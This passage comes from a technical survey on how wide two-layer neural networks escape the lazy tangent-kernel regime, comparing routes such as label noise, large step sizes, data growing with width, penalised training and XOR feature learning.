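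The earlier toy network with 400 neurons shows how the process works. Its kernel starts at 401, its output at 1, and its label is 0. A step size of 3/401 is one and a half times the limit, and the exact update equations give:

| Step | Output | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 401 |
| 4 | 16 | 400 |
| 6 | 61 | 391 |
| 7 | −104 | 361 |
| 8 | 114 | 255 |
| 9 | −21 | 52 |
| End of training | 0 | 30 |

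At first the output roughly doubles in size and flips sign at each step, while the kernel barely changes. By step 8 the kernel has dropped below 2/η = 267, and the output starts to shrink. By the end, every input weight has fallen from size 1 to about 0.27.

The neurons shrink through the same second-order term as under label noise. In this network, a step taken when the output is f multiplies the total layer imbalance by 1 − η²f². At this step size, label noise with σ = 1 would remove about 0.006% of the imbalance per step, while a single step removes 73% of it when the output reaches 114.

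This is by far the fastest route. With 10,000 neurons the output has further to grow, but this takes only about five more steps at the same multiple of the limit. However, the range of usable step sizes is narrow. In the toy model, the kernel falls only while ηK is below 4. Above that, the kernel grows and training diverges.

In many networks, the largest kernel eigenvalue grows during training until it reaches the stability limit, then hovers around it, a state called the edge of stability. A lazy network is unlikely to reach the limit if its largest eigenvalue starts well below it, because its kernel hardly changes.

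Jiang and colleagues measure how well the kernel matches the labels at the edge. For a list of labels y and a table K of kernel values, their measure is

yᵀKy / (||y||² ||K||)

where ||K|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when K is a positive multiple of yyᵀ. In a linear network, a four-layer network and a vision transformer, larger step sizes led to higher alignment. The alignment rose mainly while the largest eigenvalue was falling. In the four-layer network, trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, it rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step in those periods. While the eigenvalue was growing, it rose by at most 0.0003 per step and sometimes fell.

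Their theory explains this for a two-layer linear network whose small starting weights have already made all its neurons parallel. The kernel table is then c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where the columns of X are the training inputs, c is the norm of the output weights and v lists the hidden layer's responses to the inputs. Training repeats a cycle:

1. c² grows until the largest eigenvalue reaches the stability limit.
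2. c² keeps growing, and the error begins to oscillate more and more widely along one direction.
3. The large error pushes c² down, while a second-order term in the step size makes ||v||² grow.
4. The eigenvalue falls below the limit and the oscillation dies down.

Over a cycle, ||v||² grows relative to c². Since v is by then nearly proportional to the labels, the kernel becomes more aligned with them. This is further feature learning in a network that is already in the rich regime, whereas the catapult mechanism can take a network out of the lazy regime.

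### Very long training with small steps

With a fixed training set and infinitely small steps, a very wide network with the standard starting weights stays lazy. It can leave the lazy regime if the training set grows with the network. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, keep the ratio n/(md) of examples to input weights constant. Their labels depend on one direction of the input, plus noise that stays fixed throughout training. They hold every input weight vector at length 1, so training can change only its direction.

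All output weights start at γ√m, and the network divides its output by m, which together give the usual lazy scaling. Training then has up to three stages:

- In a time of order 1/m, each neuron moves about 1/√m and the network learns the best linear approximation to the target.
- In a time of order 1, each neuron moves a distance of order 1, but perpendicular to the direction that matters. The training error falls and the test error stays the same.
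- In a time of order m, the output weights grow by a constant factor until the network fits the noisy labels.

The last stage occurs only if γ starts below the interpolation threshold, the smallest value at which the network can fit its labels without changing its output weights. If γ starts above the threshold, the network fits them in a time of order 1 and then stops. During the slow growth, the input weights adjust so quickly that at each moment the network behaves almost as if its output weights were fixed.

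Only the output weights take a time proportional to the width to grow. The neurons move well beyond 1/√m in a time of order 1. Ignoring constants, in a network of 10,000 neurons this movement takes 10,000 times as long as the initial linear fit, and the output weights take 10,000 times as long again to grow.

During this escape, the neurons never align with the relevant direction, and the test error rises as the output weights grow. If the output weights start at order 1 instead, which is mean-field scaling, the neurons align with that direction in a time of order 1. But if training continues for a time of order m or longer, they lose this alignment and the test error approaches that of a fixed-kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

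Most of these results come from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. They are not fully rigorous, but they agree well with simulations of SGD on ordinary two-layer networks. However, Montanari and Urbani prove that the output weights grow at most linearly in time under mean-field scaling. It follows that, for bounded activation functions, overfitting cannot begin before a time of order m^(1/4).

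### Moving neurons in chosen directions

Nichani and colleagues design the training so that neurons move far in directions that help learn the target. The target is the sum of a polynomial of degree at most k and a few terms of the form (β·x)^(k+1), each of which depends on a single direction β. A fixed tangent kernel can learn the low-degree polynomial alone from about d^k examples, but needs about d^(k+1) for the sum. For k = 1 and d = 100, these are 100 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

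The second-order part of the network's Taylor expansion can learn the extra terms from about d^k examples, but only if the neurons move much farther than 1/√m. Such movements could change the linear part of the expansion and spoil the predictions. The proof avoids this by giving each neuron's displacement a random sign. The second-order part stays the same because it contains the square of each displacement, while the changes to the linear part nearly cancel.

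To find such a solution by training, Nichani and colleagues sort the neurons' possible movements by how much they change the linearised output on typical inputs. Movements with a large effect can fit the low-degree polynomial, those with a medium effect tend to spoil the test predictions, and those with a small effect let the neurons move far. Penalties added to the loss limit the harmful movements. The theorem guarantees that gradient descent with a little random noise reaches a small test error from about d^k examples, in a number of steps polynomial in the width. The noise prevents training from stalling at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss can still fall in some direction.

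If the movement in the proof's solution is spread evenly, each neuron moves at most about (d^(k−1)/m)^(1/4). For k = 1 and 10,000 neurons, this is around 0.1, ten times the threshold of Zhang and colleagues. One penalty involves the fourth power of each displacement, so it is large when a few neurons do all the moving. Many neurons therefore move, though the theorem does not show that all of them do.

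In an experiment with 100 dimensions, 1,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, Nichani and colleagues trained only the linear and second-order parts of the network. The training error fell to nearly zero with or without the main penalty, but the test error levelled off near 0.6 without it and reached about 0.2 with it. Standard two-layer networks may not need the penalties. Trained with plain gradient descent, they learned a quadratic plus a sparse cubic term from a number of examples that grew roughly like d², the rate the theory gives for k = 2.

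### When only some neurons learn features

A network can succeed even if only some of its neurons learn features. *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) proves this for the XOR problem. Each input has d entries of ±1, and the label is −x₁x₂, so only the first two entries matter. A fixed tangent kernel needs about d² examples, but Glasgow proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by minibatch SGD needs only d, up to powers of log d.

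The network starts with small weights in both layers and a factor of 1/m on the output, which puts it near a saddle point rather than in the lazy regime. While its output is close to zero, each neuron's gradient hardly depends on the other neurons. A neuron with a positive output weight should respond to inputs whose first two entries differ, and one with a negative output weight should respond to inputs whose first two entries agree. The signal is the part of a neuron's input weights that produces this response. It starts at about 1/√d of the length of the neuron's input weight vector and grows by a fraction of about 0.4η per step. In 100 dimensions, the signal takes about 6/η steps to grow tenfold and become comparable in size to the rest of the input weights.

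Some neurons start with too little signal to be tracked in the proof. But after about log(d)/η steps, each of the four possible pairs (x₁, x₂) has a strong signal in at least a tenth of all neurons. These four groups of neurons do not overlap, so at least 40% of neurons have learned a feature, though the rest may have learned nothing useful.

The other neurons matter little because the two layers amplify each other. A larger signal makes the output weight grow faster and vice versa, so both grow exponentially. Glasgow shows that the remaining neurons grow no faster than the weakest of the four groups. A strong neuron that is ten times as large as a weak one is still ten times as large after both double.

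With fixed output weights, the neurons would grow linearly. If a strong neuron of size 10 and a weak one of size 1 each grew by 10, the strong one would end up less than twice as large as the weak one. Glasgow's proof method would then fail, because the neurons without a clear signal could come to affect the output.

*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the result to normally distributed inputs whose label depends on the sign of x₁x₂. This is harder because many inputs lie very close to the boundary between the two classes. Neurons also grow at different rates, so the proof tracks the average neuron size in each of four groups and shows that these averages stay nearly equal. Training again uses about d examples, up to powers of log d. The bound on the loss is much weaker, at order 1/√(log log d), an expression that is still about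 0.6 when d is one million.

Braun and Imaizumi also found that flipping 5% of the labels clearly worsened test performance, although the learned boundary shifted only slightly. Their network starts outside the lazy regime, so label noise can't help it escape, but the noise still has harmful effects.

The routes compare as follows. The XOR result is included because it is a route to features, although its network never starts out lazy.

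| Route | What changes | How many neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | input weights shrink | nearly all | about 2/(σ²η²√m) steps |
| Weight decay | both layers shrink | nearly all | about 1/(ηλ√m) steps |
| Steps above the stability limit | input weights shrink | all, in the toy network | about log m steps |
| Small steps, data growing with width | neurons turn, then output weights grow | all | order 1 for turning, order m for growth |
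| Chosen directions | input weights move far | many | polynomial in m |
| XOR from small weights | both layers grow | at least 40% | about log(d)/η steps |

### Noise that fades as the network fits

Training can stay lazy even with noise. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) approximate SGD by a continuous random process. Its noise comes from the differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it disappears once the network fits them all. Oberweis and Cayci multiply the network's output by a constant α and initialize the network so that its output is zero.

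Their first exit time is the first moment at which the full list of weights has moved more than a distance R from its start. Within this distance, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table stays positive. They show that the probability of an exit before any given time is at most a constant divided by α. The argument has three steps:

1. Until the exit, the expected loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast.
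2. The remaining error limits both the gradient and the noise, so the expected movement over all of training is finite and of order 1/α.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability of moving more than R is at most the expected movement divided by R.

The published proof bounds the movement at a fixed time and then applies the bound at the exit time, which is random. That step needs a further argument, which Doob's maximal inequality, a standard tool, provides with a larger constant.

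The second step fails with label noise, because the noise never fades and the movement keeps accumulating. The two definitions of exit also differ. Oberweis and Cayci limit the total movement of all the weights to R, which does not shrink like 1/√m, so individual neurons could cross the threshold of Zhang and colleagues without causing an exit under Oberweis and Cayci's definition.

In simulations with 600 tanh neurons, 16 input dimensions and 800 examples, the weights stayed closer to their initial values as α increased from 1/8 to 256. For the larger values of α, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue levelled off above zero, while at α = 1/8 it kept falling slowly.
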